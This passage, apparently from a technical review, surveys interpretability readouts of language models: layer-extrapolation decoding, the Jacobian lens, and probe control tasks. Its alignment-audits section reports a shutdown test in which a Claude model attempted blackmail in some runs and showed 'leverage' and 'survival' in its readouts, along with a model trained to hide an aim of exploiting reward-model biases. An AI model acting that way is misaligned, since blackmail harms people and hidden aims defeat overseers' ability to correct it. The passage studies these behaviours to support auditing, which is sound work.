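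The algorithm then takes the most probable tokens and keeps those whose probability either rose at every step or fell at every step over roughly the last ten layers. It fits a line to each token's probabilities and extends it about five layers past the last one. Finally, it subtracts an early layer, as DoLa does, but chooses that layer by its entropy.

Unlike Sharma and colleagues, Das and colleagues extrapolate probabilities, and a straight line through probabilities soon leaves the range from 0 to 100%. Olympia's probabilities of 5%, 15% and 40% would reach 125% at "layer 37". Das and colleagues rescale the results so that the top tokens still rank above the rest, but their order can change. The rescaled figures are useful for ranking but are hard to read as a forecast of any layer's probabilities.

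They also switched off parts of the method one at a time. The scores below are the percentage of questions in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA for which LLaMA-7B ranked the best answer first.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 25.6 |
| Extrapolation alone | 26.8 |
| DoLa | 32.2 |
| DoLa with extrapolation | 34.3 |
| Das and colleagues' contrast, without extrapolation | 32.7 |
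| Das and colleagues' full method | 36.1 |
| Full method, extrapolating all top tokens | 30.5 |

Extrapolation adds one point alone and two or three in combination with the contrast, but most of the improvement comes from the contrast. Extrapolating every top token, including those without a steady trend, is worse than not extrapolating. Accuracy also fell quickly when Das and colleagues extrapolated too far. On LLaMA-33B, the full method scored 29.9 on the same measure, below the unmodified model's 31.7.

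### DeLTa's virtual layer

DeLTa fits a least-squares line to each token's logits over the last two to seven layers, where the logits change fairly linearly. For each model and task, He and colleagues used accuracy on a separate set of questions to choose how many layers to fit and where to read the line. They considered only two reading points, the last real layer and half a layer beyond it.

He and colleagues compared DeLTa with two simple baselines, the raw output and the raw output with DoLa's plausibility filter. The table shows their scores, as percentages, and the layers they chose. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and the other two models have 32.

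| Model and task | Raw | Filter only | DeLTa | Layers fitted | Layer read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 64.1 | 60.7 | 65.4 | 26–28 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 39.1 | 44.1 | 44.1 | 27–28 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 11.5 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 27–28 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, StrategyQA | 76.9 | 78.1 | 81.2 | 25–28 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 78.7 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 27–28 | 28 |
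| Mistral-7B, TruthfulQA | 53.8 | 40.9 | 47.0 | 31–32 | 32.5 |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 51.3 | 54.5 | 54.1 | 28–32 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 16.0 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 27–32 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 65.3 | 69.7 | 72.5 | 29–32 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 31.0 | 35.8 | 38.2 | 26–32 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 44.0 | 46.9 | 48.9 | 30–32 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 50.0 | 53.8 | 53.8 | 31–32 | 32 |
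| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 14.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 31–32 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, StrategyQA | 64.0 | 66.0 | 72.1 | 28–32 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 42.8 | 47.8 | 50.1 | 28–32 | 32 |

In 13 of the 15 rows, DeLTa evaluates its line at the model's actual last layer, so it does not extrapolate. He et al. call this smoothing.

In five of those rows, DeLTa doesn't smooth anything, because its line is fitted to only two points, the last layer and the one before, and passes exactly through both. The line's value at the last layer is therefore the model's own logit, so DeLTa reduces to the filter and the two scores are identical. He and colleagues nevertheless take Qwen's rise from 39.1% to 44.1% on TriviaQA with these settings as a sign that DeLTa extracts more factual knowledge than filtering alone.

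The largest gain over the filter, 6.1 points for Llama on StrategyQA, comes from smoothing. Writing s(l) for a token's logit at layer l, the least-squares formula for layers 28 to 32, read at layer 32, works out as

0.6 · s(32) + 0.4 · s(31) + 0.2 · s(30) + 0 · s(29) − 0.2 · s(28)

The formula leaves a token's score unchanged if it has risen in a straight line. If the score stayed at 7 through layer 31 and then jumped to 10, the formula lowers it to 8.8. This partly undoes a sudden change in the last layer, which is nearly the opposite of continuing a late rise. The StrategyQA result suggests that several late readouts together can be better than the last one alone, but it doesn't support carrying the trend past the last layer.

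That leaves TruthfulQA on Qwen and Mistral as the only real extrapolations. For Mistral, the line passes through two points, so DeLTa is the same as Sharma and colleagues' formula with b = 0.5. DeLTa beat the filter in both cases, by 4.7 and 6.1 points. But the raw output was better than either on Mistral, and only 1.3 points behind DeLTa on Qwen.

### How much of the gain could be sharpening

A method can raise accuracy without adding any information, by making the distribution more peaked. Multiplying every logit in the Washington example by 1.5 changes the 60–40 split in favour of Seattle to 65–35. The order of the tokens stays the same, so greedy decoding, which always picks the top token, produces the same text. Sampling, which picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, will choose unlikely ones less often and usually make fewer mistakes.

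A contrast between layers can sharpen the output by accident. Suppose the early layer gives every token the same score. Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the softmax output, so Sharma and colleagues' formula reduces to (1 + b) · score(L), the final scores multiplied by a constant. The formula can change which token scores highest only if the early layer scores tokens differently.

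The plausibility filter has a similar effect because it removes the unlikely tokens that random sampling would sometimes pick. He and colleagues sampled at random from nearly the full distribution, so the filter could help a lot. For Llama on GSM8K, it accounts for 5.0 of the 7.3 points by which DeLTa beats the raw output. The runs with the filter or DeLTa also penalised repetition, while the raw runs did not, so those 5.0 points are not due to filtering alone. Because none of the baselines used greedy decoding, the table doesn't show how much of the remaining gain depends on random sampling.

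Two studies of models that describe images found that the filter could explain most of the benefit of a related method. That method compares the model's scores for an image with its scores for a distorted copy or a misleading prompt, which is meant to keep the model from describing objects that aren't in the image. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) found that the filter turns random sampling into something close to greedy decoding. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, found that greedy decoding accounts for most of the reported improvement in captions.

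Bendre and colleagues then replaced the contrast with random numbers of similar size and kept the filter. The captions scored as well as before or better. These studies contrast inputs rather than layers, so their finding about random numbers may not carry over to DoLa. The effect of the filter should carry over, because the filter works on the final distribution in the same way.

DoLa's original results hold up better against this objection. Chuang and colleagues used greedy decoding for the written answers to TruthfulQA and for StrategyQA, both with and without DoLa, so sharpening cannot explain the gains. The choice of layer also mattered. On the news passages, contrasting with a random early layer cut LLaMA-13B's accuracy from 61.1% to 53.8%, while contrasting with the layer DoLa chose raised it to 62.5%.

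The multiple-choice results are less secure. One measure on TruthfulQA adds up the probability that a model gives to all the true answers. On this measure, DoLa raised LLaMA-7B from 40.6 to 52.2. When Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax, the score rose to 63.8, so about half the total gain came from a change in how they computed the scores.

More recent models seem to benefit less. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tried seven settings of DoLa on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions. On 200 TruthfulQA questions, between 58% and 60% of its answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 61% under greedy decoding. A difference that small could be due to chance, and Sun had to rewrite DoLa because the official code didn't work with the model. Still, no setting came close to the 12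 to 17 point gain that Chuang and colleagues reported. Sun suggests that instruction training may already achieve much of what such adjustments can.

### Wrong answers rise too

Extrapolation helps only if correct tokens gain on incorrect ones. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined cases where this fails. They used the logit lens to compare correct and incorrect factual answers that models had given with at least 95% confidence.

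In Mistral-7B, the top token's lead over the runner-up stayed near zero through layer 26 and then grew past 4 logits within three layers, for wrong answers as well as right ones. Huang and colleagues selected answers by their final confidence, so both groups were bound to end with a large lead, but their leads in earlier layers could have differed and did not. Extending a line through the last few layers would make both kinds of answer look even more certain.

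In these confident errors, the right token was usually not a close second. It ranked below 50th in more than 35% of cases, and decoders trained on the hidden states didn't recover it either. DoLa's filter also prevents a correction when the top token has more than about 91% of the probability, because it keeps only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the top one, and no other token can then meet that threshold.

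Huang and colleagues found that DoLa removed 27 of 324 confident errors (8.3%) made by LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, while keeping 97.1% of the correct answers. Extrapolating is more promising for close decisions such as the one between Seattle and Olympia.

### Extrapolating to a larger model

The same formula works along axes other than depth, such as the amount of preference data used in training. The best-developed case is model size. *Contrastive Decoding* subtracts the log probabilities of a small model from those of a large one, on the idea that the small model makes more of the typical mistakes. In *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) proved that under certain conditions this subtraction extrapolates to what they call a "huge and hypothetical" model.

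They study a version in which a setting T weakens the subtraction:

contrast = logit of large model − (1/T) · logit of small model

The theorem has two conditions. T must be greater than 1, and each token's logit must change in a straight line with the logarithm of model size. The contrast then equals (1 − 1/T) times the logit of a model of size

(large^T / small)^(1/(T − 1))

where "large" and "small" are the numbers of parameters in the two models. This is Sharma and colleagues' line again, with the logarithm of size in place of depth and b = 1/(T − 1). The factor in front only makes the distribution flatter.

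The Pythia family includes models with 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters, and the larger is about 99 times the size of the smaller. With T = 2, the hypothetical model extrapolated from these two is about 99 times the size of the larger one, at about 680 billion parameters. With T = 4 it has about 32 billion, and as T approaches 1 its size goes to infinity. Choosing T therefore also sets the size of the hypothetical model. Chang and colleagues note that the best T differs from task to task, and suspect that this is because the straight-line condition often fails.

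The theorem also explains why the two models should come from the same family. The line extends every difference between them, whatever its cause. If the small model mentions Biden more often than the large one because it was trained on different texts, the contrast will favour Trump.

#### Obvious blindness

Chang and colleagues give an example in which extending the trend gives the wrong answer. A question contains enough clues that even a tiny model picks "Bees". The large model also picks "Bees", but it rates "Invertebrates" as plausible too. The contrast between the models then ranks "Invertebrates" first, although many invertebrates don't fit the clues.

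Suppose the small model gives "Bees" a logit of 8 and "Invertebrates" 3, while the large model gives them 9 and 7. With T = 2, the line reaches 10 for "Bees" and 11 for "Invertebrates". The filter doesn't prevent this, because "Invertebrates" is only 2 logits behind in the large model. Chang and colleagues call the problem "obvious blindness", because the contrast penalises an answer for being clear from the start.

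The scores follow the same pattern as in the Washington example. One token leads and its score hardly changes, while another starts far behind and catches up. Here the leader is correct, not the token that catches up as in the Washington example. The scores don't distinguish the two cases, so a rule that uses only the scores at two points must get one of them wrong.

#### Asymptotic probability decoding

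To remedy this, Chang and colleagues use more points and a curve that levels off. For each likely token, they take the probabilities from a series of models of increasing size, fit an exponential curve to them, and treat the curve's limit as the probability from an infinitely large model. The probability of "Bees" can then stay high instead of being overtaken by that of a token rising faster.

Running every model in the series for each token would be slow. Chang and colleagues therefore fine-tune the small model on a sample of Wikipedia so that subtracting its output from the large model's approximates the limits. They call this method asymptotic probability decoding, or APD.

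Extrapolation across model size is easier to test than extrapolation across depth, because larger models often exist. Chang and colleagues compared APD on Pythia 6.9B with the real Pythia 12B. The table gives the perplexity of the correct answers, where lower is better. The "curve only" column shows results for a version that fits the curves directly, without fine-tuning the small model.

| Task | Pythia 6.9B | Contrast | APD | Curve only | Pythia 12B |
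|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 2.26 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.38 | 6.18 | 5.88 | 8.25 | 8.14 |
| QASC (science, with relevant facts supplied) | 5.70 | 5.69 | 5.02 | 5.73 | 4.78 |
| ARC (science) | 4.43 | 4.38 | 4.31 | 4.46 | 4.06 |

APD beat the plain contrast on all four tasks, and beat the real 12B model on two. But its gains over Pythia 6.9B follow a different pattern from the 12B model's. APD's gain was about ten times as large as the 12B model's on CommonsenseQA, but only a third as large on ARC. APD is meant to estimate the output of an infinitely large model, so it needn't match the 12B one, but if both follow the same trend in size, their gains ought to be largest on roughly the same tasks.

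The curves on their own barely improved the output, and on three of the tasks made it slightly worse. Most of APD's gain therefore depends on fine-tuning the small model, so it is hard to credit that gain to a trend already present in the Pythia family.

Even a perfect forecast based on model size would describe a different model, because a 680-billion-parameter Pythia would have its own weights from its own training. Its answer might be a good one to give a user, but it wouldn't be the output the 6.9-billion-parameter model was about to produce.

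### Better answers and accurate forecasts

Extrapolating over depth seems to avoid that problem, since all the readouts come from one model. If such a method beats greedy decoding, the filter and a contrast with a random layer, the best explanation is that the intermediate states contain information about the right answer that the model's final ranking doesn't fully use. This is the first and weakest of the three claims a hypothetical output can support. DoLa came close to beating all three baselines on the original LLaMA models.

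None of the studies of depth tests whether such a method forecasts another layer. They all score their methods by whether the answers are correct, but an accurate forecast has to match what the extra layer would have produced, even if that is wrong. If a 33-layer version of the model would still have answered Seattle, a method that produces Olympia has corrected the model instead of predicting it. Higher benchmark accuracy could result from either correction or accurate prediction.

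Researchers chose different settings for different benchmarks, which suggests that the method corrects the model's output rather than simulating another layer, since a real 33rd layer would have the same weights for every question. For Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues started their line at layer 28 for StrategyQA, layer 30 for TruthfulQA and layer 31 for TriviaQA. Chuang and colleagues contrasted the last layer of LLaMA-7B with the upper half of the model for TruthfulQA and with the lower half for StrategyQA. How best to choose the early layer is still an open question, and *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes basing the choice on the model's attention.

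Researchers also need correct answers to choose these settings. He and colleagues tried each combination of window and reading point on questions whose answers they knew, and kept the most accurate one. Part of the extrapolated output's accuracy therefore comes from those known answers, not from the model's own trend.

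## The view that a readout shows what the model is disposed to say

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) gave this prompt to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found "spider" in readouts from its intermediate layers. The model then answered "8".

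This readout is hard to describe as an unfinished prediction, because "spider" would make no sense as the next word. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues interpret such words as ones the model is disposed to say. On their account, the hidden state contains something that, on average over many contexts, would make the model more likely to say "spider", immediately or later in the text. They look for these words with a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

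### How the Jacobian lens works

Suppose someone nudges the hidden state at one token position by a small amount. The remaining layers pass the nudge on, so the final state at that position changes slightly. Attention also carries the effect to later positions. If the nudge is small enough, doubling it doubles the effect, so a matrix can describe the relationship:

change in the final state at position t′ ≈ J(t, t′) · nudge at position t

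This matrix is the Jacobian. Working backwards through the network from the final states, as in training, gives the effect of every possible nudge, so there is no need to apply them one by one.

The Jacobian depends on the text. A nudge towards the spider concept might raise the logit of "spider" in one text and the logit of "8" in another. The table below gives made-up changes in both logits.

| Text the model is reading | "spider" | "8" |
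|---|---|---|
| A list of animals | +3 | 0 |
| A question about the number of legs | 0 | +4 |
| A story set in an attic | +2 | 0 |
| An article about webs | +3 | 0 |
| Average | +2 | +1 |

The average favours "spider" because the concept leads to that word in many texts, but to "8" only when the text asks about legs. Gurnee and colleagues average to separate a general disposition to say a word from the use of a concept in one context. They averaged across a thousand 128-token passages and every pair of positions in which the first could affect the second. A lens made from as few as ten passages beat the logit lens and the tuned lens at finding intermediate concepts.

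The result is one matrix J for each layer. Applying it to a hidden state, followed by the usual last steps, gives the readout:

J-lens at layer l = W · norm(J · h(l))

If J left the vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The formula also extrapolates, because a Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, while the lens multiplies it by the entire hidden state. The lens in effect replaces all the later layers with a fixed matrix. The real layers may respond quite differently to a large change, so the scores are more useful for ranking words than for estimating how likely the model is to say them.

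The J-lens also doesn't show when the model might say a word, because it averages over the current position and all later ones. An earlier method, *Future Lens* (2023), tried to read the tokens at later positions from a single hidden state. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes the J-lens readout as an average over expected future readouts, dominated by the near future and a few critical positions. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), using only the 20% of position pairs with the largest Jacobians made the lens better at finding intermediate concepts on five of six tasks in Qwen3-8B.

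### What each lens leaves out

The logit lens skips the remaining layers, and the tuned lens predicts their result. The J-lens instead ranks words by how much the contents of the hidden state would tend to promote them, whether or not they fit the current sentence.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on a prompt that required the model to think of Mars and answer "red". They number layers from 0 to 100 by percentage of the model's depth. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. It had learned to predict the answer so well that the intermediate step, Mars, no longer appeared at the top of its readouts.

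Gurnee and colleagues then tested the lenses on six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate concept, including arithmetic, poetry and translation. The J-lens recovered these concepts best on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens, however, best matched the model's own next-token distribution, and the J-lens matched it less well than even the logit lens through most of the model. They regard this as "a feature rather than a defect", since they did not design the J-lens to predict the next token.

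The comparison also casts doubt on some tuned-lens readouts. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from its constant vector b. This could explain why Gupta and colleagues found so many common words in early tuned-lens readouts of other models. If their lenses behaved the same way, those words came from the lens, not the model.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the work, attributes much of the J-lens's advantage to its inclusion of later positions. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he gives the example of a model reading the name "Michael Jordan". The model retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" immediately, before it is clear which of them will be relevant. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word but a plausible later one, so a lens that covers only the next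 word can easily miss it. In the tests by Gurnee and colleagues, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

### Swapping one concept for another

A readout might contain "spider" even if the model made no use of it. To check, Gurnee and colleagues changed the hidden state and let the rest of the model run. The J-lens assigns a direction v to each token in the vocabulary, so they could write the state as

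h = s · v(spider) + a · v(ant) + everything else

and exchange the two amounts:

swapped h = a · v(spider) + s · v(ant) + everything else

The swap turns a state with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" into one with 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant". After this swap was made at every token position, the model gave 6 as the number of legs on the web-spinning animal.

On 50 prompts of this kind, swapping the intermediate concept for a random one of the same type produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The direction for "spider" might overlap with the one for "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly. If so, swapping the concepts and swapping the answers should work at the same depth. The concept swap worked about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the concept to compute the answer. Nanda finds this persuasive,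 but reports that in a replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

Swaps were less dependable when the same concept had to work in many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" correctly changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded 76 times at normal strength and 101 times at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers. The model may process small numbers without using these directions, or its number concepts may not correspond to the tokens for numbers.

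These swaps involve only a small part of the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of states that a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, can produce when added together in positive amounts. For 90 two-step questions, they built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging hidden states from other prompts that implied it. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space, with roughly 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the concept's J-space part fixed while swapping the remainder, the rate fell to 6%. Most of the remainder's influence on the answer therefore passed through the J-space in later layers.

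### Dispositions that wait for an occasion

An experiment on introspection provides the clearest case of a disposition in the everyday sense. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report any that it detected. Meanwhile, they added the J-lens direction for a word such as "lightning" to the hidden states on the user's message. In most trials, the model named the planted word in its report but did not start talking about it before then, so the change had made the word available without forcing the model to say it.

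The same idea led them to counterfactual reflection training, which teaches a model what to say if someone interrupts it and asks it to reflect. Learning this also changes what the model does when nobody interrupts it.

The contents of the readouts also depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage preceded by one of two questions. When the model was asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the readouts at three positions in the passage. When it was asked which word would come next, "adjective" appeared at none, even though the model correctly supplied an adjective. The result may not extend to every architecture. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that in looped models, asking for a concept made no difference to how highly it ranked.

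A word can also rank highly in a readout when the model doesn't go on to act on it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the beginning of its reply, picking the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the readouts right after that choice. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given, and it never argued for the one it had originally preferred. The readout would have been wrong as a forecast of the model's reply. It could still be accurate as a disposition averaged over other contexts, but the test doesn't show what would have made the model voice an objection.

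### Suppressing the J-space

If the model reasons with these concepts, removing them should damage its reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by removing the part of the hidden state along the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, in a range of layers. They left in place any direction whose word was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid deleting the answer itself.

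The strongest version of this treatment reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions from almost perfect to nearly zero. Its performance on translation, summarising, analogies and writing sonnets fell well below that of the untreated Haiku 4.5. But Sonnet 4.5 still classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice general knowledge questions, and found answers in a given text about as well as before. Ordinary text prediction also changed much less than the two-step answers.

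The model's performance on school mathematics fell less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model can keep intermediate results in its written text instead of in the J-space.

Smaller interventions explain why some tasks survive. When the model read a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" across the question made it name French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. When asked to continue the passage instead, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts in both cases, so its presence alone does not show that the model is using the concept for its current task. The model can also use information that does not appear in the readouts. It must have tracked line length to break text at a consistent width, but no numbers appeared in the readouts until a question required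 the count.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that models use the J-space for reporting and flexible reasoning, while routine processing can bypass it. They compare it to the global workspace in neuroscience, a theory that information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. They take no position on whether models have experiences. As with the logit lens, a word's absence from the readout is only weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

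### Where the readouts make sense

In Claude models, the J-lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. From about layer 38 to layer 92, the top words tend to name concepts that persist over several tokens. In the last few layers, the top words are predictions of the next token, and all three lenses agree.

An arithmetic prompt shows the middle stage. Given "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49. The J-lens ranked 21 highest at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only near the end. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this order without the lens, using differences between average hidden states. Changing 21 affected the answer at around layer 71, and changing 42 affected it at around layer 79.

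Gurnee and colleagues also looked for the start of this band without the lens. They mixed the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions and inserted the mixture into ordinary sentences. In early layers, the hidden state changed smoothly with the proportions. From around layer 38, it tended to settle on one country or the other. So something changes at that depth, but they leave open whether earlier layers lack concepts the model could put into words or hold them in a form the lens can't read.

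### Alignment audits

Auditors want to know what a model considers but doesn't mention. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a test in which Sonnet 4.5 handles a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut the model down is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the readouts included "leverage", "threat" and "survival". They also included "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had recognised the situation as a test.

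To see whether this recognition affected its behaviour, they removed the directions for about 30 such words and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (7%), up from none. It still declined in most runs, usually on ethical grounds.

Nanda points out that the intervention may only have stopped the model from writing words such as "test" in its reasoning, and what a model writes affects what it decides next. Nanda still expects some real effect, because blackmail never occurred without the intervention, even in runs that didn't mention a test. The result shows that removing these directions changes the model's behaviour, but it can't separate the effect of silently recognising a test from the effect of the written reasoning.

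Another audit used a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words in its readout even on questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in the readout of a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens showed neither word in the trained model. Nanda was impressed, but warns that narrow training can make a model represent the subject of that training all the time, so a hidden aim might show up less clearly in an ordinary model.

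Gurnee and colleagues also gave the readouts to an automated auditor, which had to judge 18 claims about Opus 4.6's processing in six transcripts. On four of the six, the auditor did about as well with the readouts as with natural language autoencoders, which describe hidden states in sentences but take more compute. It did much worse with the readouts on a transcript about reward hacking, where they contained only suggestive words such as "reward" and "contestant". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements treated as correct came from earlier results with the autoencoders, which weakens the comparison.

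### Limits and replications

Readers have to infer much of what a list of words means. The basic J-lens has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words and "blackmail" as the fragment "black". A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the words are related. Some readouts make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the cause is noise, concepts without a one-token name, or meaning that people fail to recognise. They do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model, partly because a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space.

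Nanda considers the J-lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, and asks for more data on false positives. Nanda's group reproduced several findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens averaged over only 25 prompts. They also found Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does it mean" in readouts for ambiguous sentences. Suppressing these tokens made the model worse at identifying what kind of text it was reading. This result is preliminary, but it is hard to explain as a forecast of what the model will say, because the tokens seem to describe a problem the model is working on.

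An informal replication on two small GPT-2 models measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and fitting it to more text did not help. This agrees with the original work, in which the J-lens was also the worst next-token predictor in Claude. The J-lens was also worse at predicting the tokens one to five places further on, which is more troubling because it is meant to pick up words the model may say later. But a general disposition need not match what comes next in a particular text, and the replication did not test intermediate concepts or swaps.

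A separate engineering test suggests one cause. On GPT-2 medium, the J-lens gave too much weight to punctuation and grammar. Mixing in some of the logit lens, by adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J, improved the J-lens's agreement with the model's next token at every layer. At layer 12, the mixture scored slightly higher than the logit lens alone (0.294 against 0.275). The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether small models have the same kind of J-space as large ones.

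In other models, the simpler logit lens may often be enough. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used the J-lens on Minerva-7B to look for true answers that the model had not given, then repeated the analysis with the logit lens and found much the same pattern. The logit lens missed the true answer on four prompts, where it ranked 8th or 9th under the J-lens but between 17th and 21st under the logit lens, outside the cutoff of ten. Gurnee and colleagues also find the logit lens useful in practice, especially in later layers.

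A further difficulty is that some nudges lead to states the model would not normally reach, because the hidden states it actually produces fill only part of the space of possible vectors. Other nudges lead from one realistic state to another. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) separated the two kinds and found that much of the J-lens's explanatory power came from the unrealistic nudges, although the realistic ones had been expected to supply most of its signal. The paper suggests that the unrealistic directions still reflect the model's training. Even so, a readout that depends on them describes how the model responds to changes that its own processing might never make.

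## The view that the readout belongs to the instrument

A sceptic can accept every readout described so far and still argue that it belongs to the instrument, not the model. The hidden state at layer 30 comes from the model, but anyone who skips the last two layers has to decide what, if anything, to put in their place. The logit lens uses nothing, the tuned lens a fitted matrix, the Jacobian lens an average of the later layers' responses, and DeLTa a straight line. On the Washington prompt, the logit lens gave Seattle 95% and the tuned lens gave it 70%. Both used the same vector, so the difference must come from the instrument.

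If h is the hidden state, g the model's remaining layers and r the researcher's replacement for them, then

real output = g(h)

readout = r(h)

Any feature of the readout that would change with a different r is at least partly the researcher's work. To attribute a readout to the model, someone has to show that r only reveals what h already contains, without computing anything new from it.

### What a decoder can add

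The data processing inequality sets one limit on r. Nothing computed from the hidden state alone can carry more information about the input than the hidden state does. If the state no longer distinguishes Washington State from Washington, D.C., no lens can recover the distinction from it.

This limit ignores how hard the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. To someone with unlimited computing power it is as informative as the plain text, but to everyone else it is almost useless. They therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that an observer is able to use:

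usable information from X about Y = H(Y) − H(Y given X)

Here H(Y) is the lowest average surprise, in bits, that any predictor in V can achieve when guessing Y without seeing X, and H(Y given X) is the lowest after seeing X. If V contains every possible function, the result is ordinary Shannon information. With a smaller V, computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

For example, suppose a hidden state encodes two bits about a sentence: whether the claim is true once any "not" is removed, and whether the sentence contains "not".

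| Sentence about Washington State | Plain claim true (a) | Contains "not" (b) | Sentence true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia is the capital | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Olympia is not the capital | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Seattle is the capital | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seattle is not the capital | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If the four sentences are equally common, an observer who hasn't seen the state has one bit of uncertainty about the last column. A linear decoder can only weight the bits and add them up, so its best prediction is 50% every time and its usable information is zero. A decoder that can also multiply the bits can compute a + b − 2ab, which equals the last column, so it gets the full bit of usable information.

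Suppose the model's next layer computes the XOR and adds it to the state as a third number. This adds no Shannon information to the state, but a linear decoder can now read off the answer. The stronger decoder gives the same readout before and after that layer. Someone who applied the stronger decoder to the earlier state might report that the model had already classified the sentence as true, although the decoder had computed the XOR itself.

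A linear decoder can do some simple computations itself, though not XOR. If one direction in the hidden state stands for capital cities and another for Washington State, the decoder's matrix can raise Olympia's score for each. Olympia then gets the highest score when both directions are present, even if no layer of the model has looked up the capital.

A decoder can also recover information that has no bearing on the model's answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models an image and asked whether it contained a particular object, such as a blue sphere. Linear probes, small decoders trained to predict one property, recovered nearly every attribute of the scene from the hidden states, including the colours of objects the models had not been asked about. Much of this information remained in the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" across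 the layers.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from what the probe itself learns. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred. Because the tags were random, a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

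Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

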